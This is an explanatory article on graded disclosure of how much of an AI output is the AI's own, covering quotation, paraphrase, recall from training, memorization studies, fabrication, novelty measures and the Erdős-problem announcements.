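# Graded disclosure of how much of an AI output is the AI's own contribution

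## The idea of reporting how much of an answer is the AI's own

Graded disclosure means stating what kind of contribution an AI system made to a text and how large it was. The more common practice is a yes-or-no label such as "made with AI", which shows only that a system was involved. Such a label describes much AI-assisted text poorly, because one answer can mix words copied from a document, paraphrase, facts from the system's training, invented details and light corrections to the user's own writing. The terminology is unsettled. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) reserves "disclosure" for the yes-or-no statement and uses "attribution" for a more detailed account of how, and how much, AI contributed.

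Suppose that a resident is writing to a city council about a trial bus scheme. The resident gives an AI assistant a draft paragraph and the city's report on the scheme, and asks for a stronger case. The assistant returns five sentences:

1. *"Weekday trips on the three trial routes rose by 12 per cent in the first year."* This is a quotation from the bus report.
2. *Most of the new passengers used to make the same journey by car.* This is a paraphrase of a passage in the bus report.
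3. *London began charging drivers to enter its centre in 2003.* The model learned this in training, and the bus report happens to contain it too.
4. *The scheme saves a regular commuter about 40 hours a year.* This figure has no source.
5. *The council should keep the service running once the trial ends.* This is the resident's own sentence, with "scheme" changed to "service" and "after" to "once".

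Nothing in the wording distinguishes the five sentences except the quotation marks around the first. The model generated those marks too, and a model can put quotation marks around words that no document contains.

### Parameters and context

A language model consists mostly of a large set of numbers, its parameters or weights. During training, a developer has the model predict words in a vast body of text and adjusts the parameters slightly as it goes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random, and later they are words like "right", "around" or "back".

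The trained model writes one word at a time. It works out how likely each possible next word is, given all the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Often several words would do equally well. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), an explanation by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", where both "overcast" and "grey" fit and a random number determines which one the model picks.

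A model's context is the text it works from, including the conversation, the user's draft, any documents and any results from tools such as a search engine. Its parametric knowledge is what it can state without being given a document. Augenstein (2026) points out in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore a supplied document that conflicts with what they learned in training.

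The model uses the same parameters to read a document as to remember what it learned in training. Even when the assistant quotes the bus report, it generates the quotation word by word and could get it wrong. Tracing a sentence to the context therefore means claiming that the model would not have given that answer without the document.

Many current assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds passages and adds them to the model's context before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each, retrieved a handful for each question, and gave them with the question to a model with 400 million parameters. In one example, the system wrote a quiz question about Ernest Hemingway, and the researchers calculated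 how much each retrieved passage mattered for each piece of a word. One passage dominated as the system began the title "The Sun Also Rises", and another dominated as it began "A Farewell to Arms". After the first piece of each title, no passage mattered more than the others. Given only "The Sun" and no passages, the same generator completed the title correctly. So a passage seems to have prompted the title, and the model's parameters seem to have supplied the rest. On one standard test, the system also correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

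The London sentence in the bus example is hard to attribute because either route would have produced it. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, give a simpler case in which a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" both when the supplied document names Paris and when the document is about melting snow. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, argue that inspecting the output cannot separate reading from recall when both lead to the same text. They ran nine models on Wikipedia passages, half of them old enough to have been in the training data and half too recent. Standard measures of how familiar a passage is to a model barely separated the two groups, scoring between 0.55 and 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing the model's internal activity with and without the passage did much better, scoring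 0.71 to 0.95. Yu and colleagues caution that earlier exposure to a passage makes recall possible but does not establish that the model recalled any particular sentence.

General rules, such as assuming that a model with the bus report in its context must have used it, are also unreliable. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models statements that contradicted facts the models had learned, and found that changing only the phrasing of the question could shift a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points.

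### Words, facts and decisions

Suppose the resident now wants to know how much of the paragraph is the assistant's. "The AI's contribution" could mean the words, the facts or ideas, or the decision about what to say, and the answer depends on which is meant.

| Sentence | Words | Fact or idea | Decision to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Passenger figure | Bus report | Bus report | Assistant |
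| 2. Former drivers | Assistant | Bus report | Assistant |
| 3. London charge | Assistant | Assistant's training | Assistant |
| 4. Forty hours | Assistant | Assistant, with no source | Assistant |
| 5. Recommendation | Resident, except two words | Resident | Resident |

By sentence count, the assistant supplied three-fifths of the wording, two-fifths of the facts and four-fifths of the decisions. All three figures are defensible, and a statement such as "60% AI" would be almost meaningless without a note of what was counted. Some cells are also open to argument. By asking for a stronger case, the resident in a sense delegated the choice of evidence, and a fact about London is hardly the assistant's own idea just because the model had learned it.

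Who made the decisions is the easiest question to overlook, because the finished text doesn't show it. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes two students. One types every word of an essay, but the AI proposed its thesis and restructured its key paragraphs. The other dictates every goal and constraint and uses the model as a typist. A detector that looked only for machine-written prose would flag the second student and not the first, even though the first left more of the decisions to the AI.

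Kim and colleagues built CoTrace, a tool that uses language models to break a conversation into specific requirements for the finished work and trace who introduced or influenced each one. They applied it to 638 logs of people working with commercial chatbots on programming, data analysis, writing and planning. People did 75–89% of the work of shaping goals, while the models did 96–99% of the work of carrying them out. The models' share of the shaping grew as the goals became more specific, with users setting the overall direction and models filling in details. These figures depend on a language model's classifications, though the researchers' manual checks put its accuracy above 90%.

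An assistant's drafts can also influence what users ask for. In a small hand-sorted sample, the assistant's most common indirect effect on users' requirements was to produce something that made the user think of a new demand. If the invented figure of forty hours prompted the resident to ask the council for a faster timetable, the resident would have chosen and worded that request, but would not have made it without the assistant. It is hard to see what percentage would express this. Even a full account of influence would not settle who is to blame. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a workshop paper on accountability, argues that a record of contributions is evidence for deciding who is responsible for a harmful judgment, but does not by itself determine the answer. If the figure turns out to be false, knowing that the assistant invented it does not settle whether the resident should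 have checked it.

### Two audiences and three reporters

The resident and the council official who later opens the letter need different things from a disclosure. The resident has the draft and the bus report at hand and could check most of the paragraph with some patience, but most needs a warning that the forty hours figure has no source. The official has only the finished text, and so cannot even tell that the recommendation is the resident's own.

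The resident's memory is not a reliable way to pass the information on. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people come up with ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot, and asked them a week later which they had done with the chatbot. Participants had the most trouble with mixed work. Compared with work done entirely alone, the odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 95% lower when the chatbot supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the person had the idea and the chatbot helped with the sentence. Participants also overestimated how well they remembered.

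Writers may see less need to disclose AI use than readers do. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) found this difference in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, a study of 727 people judging hypothetical cases. When a writer had let the AI take the lead, readers thought disclosure more necessary, while writers thought it less necessary.

The account has to come from somewhere, and there are three candidates, each with a different view of what happened.

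When someone asks the model where a sentence came from, its reply is also generated text. Experiments are needed to test whether the reply matches the sentence's real origin.

The software around the model, such as a chat application or a word processor, has better records of some things. It can compare the resident's draft, the bus report and the finished answer to find the exact quotation and the two changed words. But its logs don't show whether the London date came from the report or from the model's parameters. Software with access to the model's internal activity might do better, since *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers can detect from that activity whether an answer came mainly from context or memory.

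An outside detector usually has only the finished text. Anthropic's watermark is a deliberate signal rather than a guess from style. It replaces the random numbers that decide between near-equal word choices with numbers derived from a secret key, and anyone with the key can test for the resulting pattern. The pattern can appear only in words the model was free to choose. The wording of the quotation came from the bus report, so it cannot carry the pattern, and the two changed words in the recommendation are far too few to detect. Anthropic acknowledges that the mark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that marked text may carry ideas or data from another source, and that a missing mark does not rule out AI involvement.

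The information a reporter has may matter more than the sophistication of its method. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, examined a score that estimates the human share of a text from how well the user's prompt predicts it. They asked models to copy eight random identifiers, such as product codes, from the prompt into a news article. One model's articles averaged 85% human when the scorer had the full prompt, but the same articles averaged 15% when it had the prompt without the identifiers. A company with complete logs and an instructor with only the student's visible request could therefore reach opposite verdicts in good faith.

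### The chain of premises

A yes-or-no label doesn't show where in a text the AI intervened, what it did there or whether anyone reviewed the result. Xexéo makes this criticism of current practice in academic publishing in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026). Amin and colleagues name instructors, publishers and copyright offices among those who want to know how much of a text is a person's own. Some institutions already require part of this information. Xexéo cites guidance from the engineering society IEEE that requires authors to identify the affected sections and the level of AI use, and a 2026 policy of the Brazilian research funder CNPq that requires disclosure of the tool and its purpose. In a survey of 155 IBM employees, described in IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work*, the credit people gave an AI depended on how much it contributed,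 in what way and whether anyone had asked it to. The European Union has legally required basic labels in some cases since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

Demand does not make the thing possible. The case for graded disclosure rests on a chain of five premises:

1. People can tell the different kinds of contribution apart.
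2. Someone can know which kind occurred.
3. Whoever knows can report it truthfully.
4. The people who receive the report understand it.
5. The report serves them.

The chain of premises can hold for some parts of a text and fail for others. Comparing documents easily establishes the second premise for the quotation and the two changed words. That premise is in serious doubt for the London date, even though the distinction between reading and remembering is clear enough in principle. Truthfulness is a separate requirement from knowledge, because a company or a writer may know the facts and prefer to give a flattering summary. Even a truthful report may be misunderstood, since the bus paragraph alone has three honest percentages.

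Some early evidence suggests that the last premise should not be taken for granted. In an experiment with 40 news readers, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one. Only the detailed version lowered trust. Both disclosures led readers to check sources more often, which is arguably their purpose, and the detailed one had the larger effect. The study is small, and its detailed disclosure described editorial procedures as well as AI use, so it is only indirect evidence about a sentence-by-sentence account. Readers still proposed ways to disclose AI use, including a button that opens the details on request and a bar showing the proportion of AI involvement, as Prajod (2026) recounts in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*.

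## Verbatim copying and paraphrase

Verbatim retrieval means reproducing existing text word for word. An AI assistant can copy the text from a document in its context or reproduce text it memorized in training. In the bus example, the assistant copied the passenger figure from its context. If it had added a line from a famous speech that nobody had supplied, it would have reproduced the line from memory.

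Anyone who has the source document can check exactly whether an output copies its wording. A program searches the bus report for the quoted words and either finds them or doesn't. Such checks can also reveal copying that looks like skilled imitation. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six commercial models samples of a person's product reviews and asked for new text in the same style. They found that Gemini 3 Pro, which had seemed to be the best mimic, reused sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors do. A user who asks for a draft "in my style" may therefore get some of their own sentences back.

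*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) measured how much of a person's finished text came from a chatbot by comparing the text with the chatbot's messages in the saved conversation. Two participants had exchanged messages with the chatbot but kept little of its wording.

Checking for memorized text is harder because it requires searching the training data, which most developers keep private. An outsider can still compare an output with a suspected source. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), researchers gave models the titles and abstracts of real papers, had them write their own papers, and looked for runs of 8 and 13 words that also appeared in the originals. They filtered out runs found in the abstract, which the model could have copied from the prompt, and used an unrelated paper to estimate how many matches occur by chance. GPT-4o's overlap was slightly higher,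 probably because line breaks and hyphens in the PDF text kept the filter from catching some near-copies of the abstract.

A test for text copied from training data must ignore text that was already in the prompt. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked an open model, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that it had never seen. It succeeded equally often with both. When a model repeats words from its context, finding them in its training data is therefore no evidence that it remembered them.

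### Searching the training data

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its OLMo models, so anyone can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights the parts of an OLMo answer that occur word for word in that data and links each one to the documents containing it. The training data for one of the models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

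Scanning trillions of tokens for every phrase would take far too long, so the tool uses an index built in advance. The index, called a suffix array, stores only the positions in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts at each one. All occurrences of "Weekday trips on" are therefore next to each other in the index. A program can find them as a person finds a word in a dictionary, by opening it in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the word, and repeating. About 40 steps are enough for trillions of entries.

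For each position in the answer, OLMoTrace looks up the text from there to the end in a sorted index of the training data. The full text rarely occurs in the data, but the entries next to where it would belong share the longest possible beginning with it, so one lookup finds the longest match from that position. The tool then drops any match that lies inside a longer one or runs past the end of a sentence.

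Many short matches aren't evidence of copying, since short phrases recur by chance. Cooper and colleagues measured how often this happens by testing whether OLMo 2 32B would continue 10,000 Wikipedia passages word for word. Half came from its training data and half were too recent to be in it. With continuations of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate on the unseen ones was 1.84%. With 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and almost none of the unseen ones.

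Many studies therefore count only matches of at least 50 tokens. That rule is sensible for proving memorization, but it misses shorter quotations, such as the 16-word passenger figure in the bus paragraph. A much shorter minimum is reasonable for copies from the context, because a single report contains far fewer phrases that could match by accident.

OLMoTrace has no fixed minimum beyond this and ranks matches by rarity instead. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in a match, and a lower product means a rarer phrase. Six words that each make up one in a hundred words of the training data give a product of one in a trillion. Three words that each make up one in a hundred thousand give one in a thousand trillion, so the shorter phrase ranks as rarer. The tool keeps the rarest matches, up to 5% of the answer's token count, or 23 matches for a typical answer of 458 tokens. It then fetches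 up to ten documents for each match, merges overlapping matches, and sorts the documents by how well their words fit the whole conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds.

### Why a match does not show the cause

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that the documents OLMoTrace finds are neither causes of the answer nor evidence for it. In one example, the model writes that Seattle's Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool shows ten documents with those words. The model might have learned the sentence from any or all of them, or from other pages that state the fact differently. Some documents are not about the right subject. A language model graded the top-ranked document for each of 98 conversations and judged 63% of these documents relevant.

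Retraining a model without the matching text tests cause more directly. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some remained in the training data as near-duplicates or shorter fragments, and others were predictable patterns such as counting. When the researchers also deleted text that partly overlapped with the passages, the figure fell to about 1%. An exact match can be a real copy of something in the training data even if the model could have produced it without that particular document.

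Cooper and colleagues reject the broader conclusion that word-for-word output is unreliable evidence of memorization. They count near-duplicates as training text, and argue that a model has memorized a passage if it is much more likely to produce that passage than comparable text it wasn't trained on. Both groups' results still support the view that a long match can show that a model memorized some version of a text, but not which page it learned the text from.

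Commercial code tools already use this kind of matching. When GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, suggests code, software compares the suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. Depending on the customer's settings, the software either discards a matching suggestion or shows it with a link and any licence it finds. GitHub reports matches in fewer than 1% of suggestions. The index excludes private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and for suggestions made while a programmer types, the software checks only those the programmer accepts without changes. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), Copilot's autonomous agent highlights matches in its logs but cannot block them.

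A sample log in GitHub's documentation lists files that match a FizzBuzz program, a beginner's exercise that replaces certain numbers with words. The files come from different repositories, one under an open-source licence and another with no licence that the tool could find. The overlap is real, but many people have written nearly the same program independently, so nobody could tell from the log whether Copilot copied either file.

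### How much ordinary output is copied

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial and open chat models on 3,696 everyday writing tasks. It compared the answers with 10 terabytes of web text, used as a substitute for the private training data, and counted the characters in matching strings of at least 50 characters. Depending on the model, an average of 7% to 15% of the text was in such strings. Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and in encyclopedia articles the overlap was over 27%.

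Much of this overlap is ordinary language, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". But people copied less on similar tasks. The median human text had no matching strings, although some human movie reviews were wholesale copies of older ones. Memorization also seems to contribute, since news articles about events before a model's training cutoff had almost twice as much overlap as articles about later events. Instructions to avoid copying reduced overlap on average, but occasional matching strings of 600 to 700 characters remained. The models also reproduced real quotations and sometimes credited them to the wrong person or to nobody.

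The models in that study are now old, and web text is only a substitute for training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the complete training data of three open models. When they prompted the models with everyday sentences, 0.4% to 0.9% of the outputs contained a copied span of at least 50 tokens. With sentences that resembled the training data, the rate rose to between 1.4% and 2.8%. With no prompt, it ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%, mostly because the models produced boilerplate such as software licences and code. An audit of another open model, *Mimir* (2026), also found that matches of 50 tokens or more were very rare under ordinary prompts.

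These lower figures don't show that copying has declined since 2024, because the studies measured it differently. Fifty tokens is three to four times as long as 50 characters. Barmina and colleagues also counted outputs with at least one long match, while Aerni and colleagues measured the share of all text that matched. The open models in the 2026 study were base models, which continue a text but have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Barmina and colleagues caution against applying their results to assistants, since that training could raise or lower the rate of copying.

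A model that rarely copies in everyday use may still have memorized a lot of text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting books from production language models* that commercial models can reproduce long, nearly word-for-word stretches of some books, though most of their tests recovered 10% of a book or less. For the assistants most people use, only the developer can measure how much ordinary output repeats the training data.

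### Quotations that software inserts

Some systems prevent misquotation by having the model choose a passage and ordinary software copy it. The programmer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with an early version of the idea, which Yeung called Deterministic Quoting.

Anthropic's documentation page *Citations* describes a commercial feature that links a model's answer to passages in supplied documents. The software splits each document into sentences. As the model writes its answer, it also outputs pointers to the sentences it cites. The software then follows each pointer and extracts the passage from the document. In the documentation's example, the model writes "the grass is green", and the software attaches the sentence "The grass is green." with its position in the document.

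In the bus example, the model might point to the fourteenth sentence of the report, and the software would supply the passenger figure exactly as the city published it. The model could still point to the wrong sentence and produce an accurate quotation that has nothing to do with the claim. It could also leave a claim uncited, and Anthropic tells developers to check for missing citations. The guarantee covers only the extracted passage. The model still writes the text around it, so an interface that displays both needs to show which words the software copied.

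Liu, Blanton and colleagues mention two projects that trained models to cite. Khalifa and colleagues (2024) trained models to name documents from their training data, and Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained models to cite passages from a long document in the context. Such training may improve a model's choice of passage, but if the model writes the quotation itself, someone still has to compare it with the source. A later section covers the separate problem of whether a cited passage supports the claim.

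### From near-copy to shared idea

Paraphrase has no natural boundary separating it from verbatim copying at one end or original writing at the other. Suppose the bus report contains this sentence: *Most of the new passengers on the trial routes had previously made the same journey by car.* The table shows four successive rewrites, the second of which is the sentence the assistant gave the resident. Word overlap is the share of words in the new version that also occur in the original.

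| Version | Word overlap | Longest shared run | Same claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Most of the new passengers on the trial routes had previously made the same trip by car. | 16 of 17 (94%) | 14 words | Yes |
| 2. Most of the new passengers used to make the same journey by car. | 10 of 13 (77%) | 5 words | Yes |
| 3. Former drivers account for more than half of the added ridership. | 2 of 11 (18%) | 2 words | Nearly |
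| 4. Good public transport persuades people to leave their vehicles at home. | 0 of 11 (0%) | None | Only the general idea |

The third version still conveys the report's finding but shares only the words "of the" with the report's sentence. Its meaning also differs slightly, because someone who travelled by car was not necessarily the driver. The fourth replaces a finding about one city with a general claim that the report cannot establish.

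Word overlap can also mislead by being high when the meanings differ. Changing "previously" to "never" in the original reverses its meaning, yet 16 of the 17 words still match, as in the first version. A meaning-based measure is meant to solve both problems. It may turn each sentence into a list of numbers, designed so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, or have a language model compare the sentences directly. A good measure would match the third version to the report and distinguish "previously" from "never".

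However, similar meaning is weaker evidence of copying than shared wording. Two people who saw the same passenger survey could both write the third version without reading each other's work, but they would be much less likely to write the same 14 words in a row.

Some tools work between these extremes. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that tolerates swapped, added and missing words, and takes under 0.3 seconds on collections of more than a trillion tokens. It could plausibly find the first version in the table, but the third has almost no wording left to match. For code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke long matches into short, common fragments, so OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first. Comparing what programs do can help. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026)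 ran the generated code and found memorized functions that a text comparison had missed.

A copied research idea may share almost no wording with its source. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-generated research proposals and papers. The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original work, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point. A 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) received a 4 or 5 that the earlier papers' authors confirmed. The figure was 36% when cases in which those authors could not be reached were included.

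One proposal used the same method as a published paper on measuring a language model's uncertainty, but called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Reviewers judging novelty and feasibility in an earlier study had not noticed the overlap. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to assume plagiarism, which helped the experts find it but may also have made them too suspicious. In four cases the earlier papers' authors lowered a score by two points or more, and the published figures include those corrections.

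Gupta and Pruthi then had a model disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals and tested whether automated tools could detect them:

| Method | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Language model with both texts in front of it | 89% |
| Language model with academic search | 51% or 69%, depending on the model |
| Language model from memory alone | 1% or 33%, depending on the model |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker (36 proposals) | 0% |
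| OpenScholar, an academic search system (36 proposals) | 0% |

The language models in this test recognized a disguised copy fairly easily once they had the right paper, but finding that paper was the main obstacle. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may search better. Every proposal tested was a copy, so the results don't show how often these methods would mistake an original proposal for a copy.

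### What an assistant can label today

An assistant can truthfully label words as "quoted" if software copied them from a supplied document or confirmed that they match it. The label should name the document and the place, as in "quoted from the bus report, page 3". A quotation from memory doesn't qualify, however confident the model is. The assistant could label it "recalled, not checked", or use a search tool to find the original and compare them. If a developer finds the words in the model's training data, the label "this text also appears in" is accurate, but the evidence usually doesn't support "copied from".

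The label "paraphrased" requires a specific source passage whose meaning can be compared with the output. The sentence about former car users qualifies, because the finding comes from a local report and the model had no other likely way to learn it. The label is still less certain than "quoted", since a person or another model has to judge whether the rewording preserved the claim. Showing the original passage next to the paraphrase lets the resident judge this too.

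The London sentence doesn't qualify as "paraphrased", since the model could have recalled the date from training. "The bus report also states this" would be an accurate label. The assistant could search the report for the forty hours figure and truthfully state that it is not there. But it could not conclude that it invented the figure, because the figure might come from the training data, which nobody outside the company can search.

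## Invention and what counts as new

Suppose the resident finds that the forty-hour figure isn't in the bus report and asks whether the assistant made it up. "Made up" could mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

| Meaning | Test | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: a specific detail, such as a number, name or reference, that is false or unsupported | Look for the detail in the context and in outside sources | Yes, unless someone finds support for it |
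| Inference: a conclusion that follows from the supplied material | Give someone only that material and see whether they can reach the same conclusion | No, since the report has nothing to calculate it from |
| Recombination: known ideas or facts joined in a new way | Trace each part to an earlier source, then search for the combination | Possibly |
| New idea: a claim, method or argument that earlier work neither contains nor readily yields | Have specialists search for it, and for an easy route to it from known work | No, since the sentence states a measurement |

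A saving of 40 hours a year would count as an inference if the report stated that the new routes cut five minutes from each trip. A person who commuted both ways on 240 days a year would make 480 trips and save five minutes on each. The assistant would still have supplied the 240 days, and the resident would need to see that assumption to judge the result.

Recombination is harder to rule out. The model may have learned the figure from an article about another city's buses and attached it to this scheme. The figure would then have a source, but that source would not support the claim about this scheme.

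*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. Working without internet access, a model supported one proof by citing a numbered theorem from a paper that doesn't exist, and it gave the paper's authors, journal, volume and pages. Training the model to use search tools made such inventions rarer, but subtler errors remained. In one answer, it cited a real 1976 paper for a "classical result" that the paper doesn't contain. A catalogue search would expose the first error, but finding the second requires reading the 1976 paper.

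### Originality as a failed search

A single earlier source is enough to show that an idea is old, but a search that finds none can't show that the idea is new, because it may have missed one. An "original" label is therefore only as reliable as the search behind it, and should state what was searched and when, as in "no earlier source found in these databases as of December 2026".

A search that finds no source for a piece of content can support calling it either "fabricated" or "original". The two cases differ in how people can check the content. The forty hours figure is a claim about commuters, so it is worthless without evidence from outside the text. A mathematical proof contains its own evidence, so a reader who can follow it doesn't need to know where it came from. An idea earns credit as an invention only if the search finds no earlier source and the idea itself passes some check.

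A result can also be new to a model without being new to the world. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, tested this in August 2025 with a recent paper on gradient descent, a method that seeks the lowest point of a curve by taking repeated steps downhill. The paper's first version proved that progress follows a regular pattern for steps up to 1/L, where L measures how fast the slope can change, and that the pattern can fail above 1.75/L. The second version proved that the pattern holds up to 1.75/L. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked it to improve the bound. After 17 minutes, it proved that the pattern holds up to 1.5/L.

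Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, classify this as independent rediscovery. The source paper was too recent for the training data, Bubeck found no web searches in the model's reasoning, and the model's proof differed from the one in the second version. It was closer to a tidier form of the first version's proof, so the model inferred much of it from the supplied document. Either "original" or "copied" would have misled readers, because the field already had the result and the model did not copy its proof.

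### Measuring novelty in wording

Software can search for wording far more easily than for ideas, so automatic measures of originality usually look for unfamiliar phrases. An n-gram is a run of n words, and a text has high n-gram novelty if few of its n-grams occur in a large reference collection, such as a model's training data.

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested such a measure against the judgment of 26 professional writers. For each word in an expression, they found the longest run of words leading up to it that occurs in the training data, and calculated how often that word comes next. They combined these probabilities into a score called perplexity. If three words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/50, the product is 1/1,000 and the perplexity is 10, the same as if the writer had chosen each word from ten equally likely options.

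The writers read 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and 50 passages that open OLMo models had written from summaries of the *New Yorker* passages. They rated short expressions without seeing the scores. An expression counted as creative if it made sense on its own, fitted its context and seemed original. A small follow-up used GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, and the two studies together produced 8,618 ratings.

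A rise of one standard deviation in the novelty score roughly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. But about 91% of the ratings for expressions in the top quarter of the scale were not "creative". GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", for example, scored as highly novel but did not fit its context. The writers found only 7% of expressions original, and any measure of something so rare will produce many false positives. A more serious problem is that about a quarter of the creative expressions scored below average. "Even when you're here, you're not here" uses some of the most ordinary wording in the sample, but a writer praised it for conveying emotional distance.

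More novel wording from the OLMo models was less likely to fit its context, a pattern the human passages did not show. Training a model to raise its novelty score could therefore make its prose stranger without making it more original.

The measure is even weaker for ideas. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found that problem-solving texts and research proposals with original ideas do not necessarily contain more unusual phrases. The AI-generated proposal with the "resonance graph" combined unusual words with a borrowed method. *CLIN* (2026), a method for scoring short Persian literary texts, refines the approach by multiplying a text's rarity in the language as a whole by its rarity within its topic. That would stop an ordinary phrase about buses from scoring highly just because few texts are about buses, but it still measures wording.

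### The Erdős announcements of October 2025

Mathematics is a good place to test claims of originality because specialists can check both the proof and the literature. Even there, it can be hard to tell what is already known. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in the same area, had trouble keeping track of which ones had been solved. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom began collecting them in 2023. The collection became a website that marks each problem as open or solved, but a problem could stay "open" there because Bloom had not come across the solution.

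On 12 October 2025 Bubeck posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then reported that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, later announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to the timeline in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom objected publicly, as The Decoder reported, and Weil deleted the post.

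Changing "listed as open" to "previously unsolved" made a useful literature search sound like a mathematical breakthrough. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, mistakenly wrote that the model had regurgitated answers "as its own". Bubeck's first post had credited an earlier solution, and the misleading "previously unsolved" claim came from a person summarizing the work. When Bubeck and colleagues published their account in November, they put the ten solutions in a chapter on literature search and described a separate Erdős result in a chapter on new findings.

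Later announcements were more careful but could still turn out wrong. eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved problem 397, and that the well-known mathematician Terence Tao regarded this and two other AI solutions as original proofs. In February 2026 Feng and colleagues, whose system had also solved problem 397, noted that it was nearly identical to a 2012 exam question for Chinese high-school students. They removed it from their list of results because a solution already existed. The proof had been called original after an incomplete search, but the match doesn't show that either system copied the exam solution.

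The claim about number 728, one of the other two problems eWeek mentions, has held up better. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously, "with no prior literature found as of the date of this writing". A volunteer who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved looked for one here and found none, which supports the claim of novelty better than a quick search would. Some people also doubted for a while that the AI had worked autonomously, because they wrongly believed it had built on a person's mathematical observation.

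### Grading autonomy and novelty separately

Few people can judge the novelty of a specialized theorem, and Feng and colleagues argue that this has let misinformation about AI mathematics spread. They propose grading each result for novelty and autonomy. The novelty grades are Level 0 (negligible), Level 1 (minor), Level 2 (publishable research), Level 3 (a major advance) and Level 4 (a landmark breakthrough). There are three autonomy grades: primarily human with secondary AI input, human-AI collaboration, and essentially autonomous.

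Using two scales helps prevent the common mistake of thinking a result is important because a machine found it alone. Aletheia worked through 700 open Erdős problems and autonomously solved four that Feng and colleagues count as previously unsolved. They put three of the solutions at Level 0 and the fourth at Level 1, and remark that most of the problems were quite elementary despite decades on the open list. They left Levels 3 and 4 empty. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 would be an obvious candidate for Level 4, though by its discoverer's account it would be classed as a collaboration.

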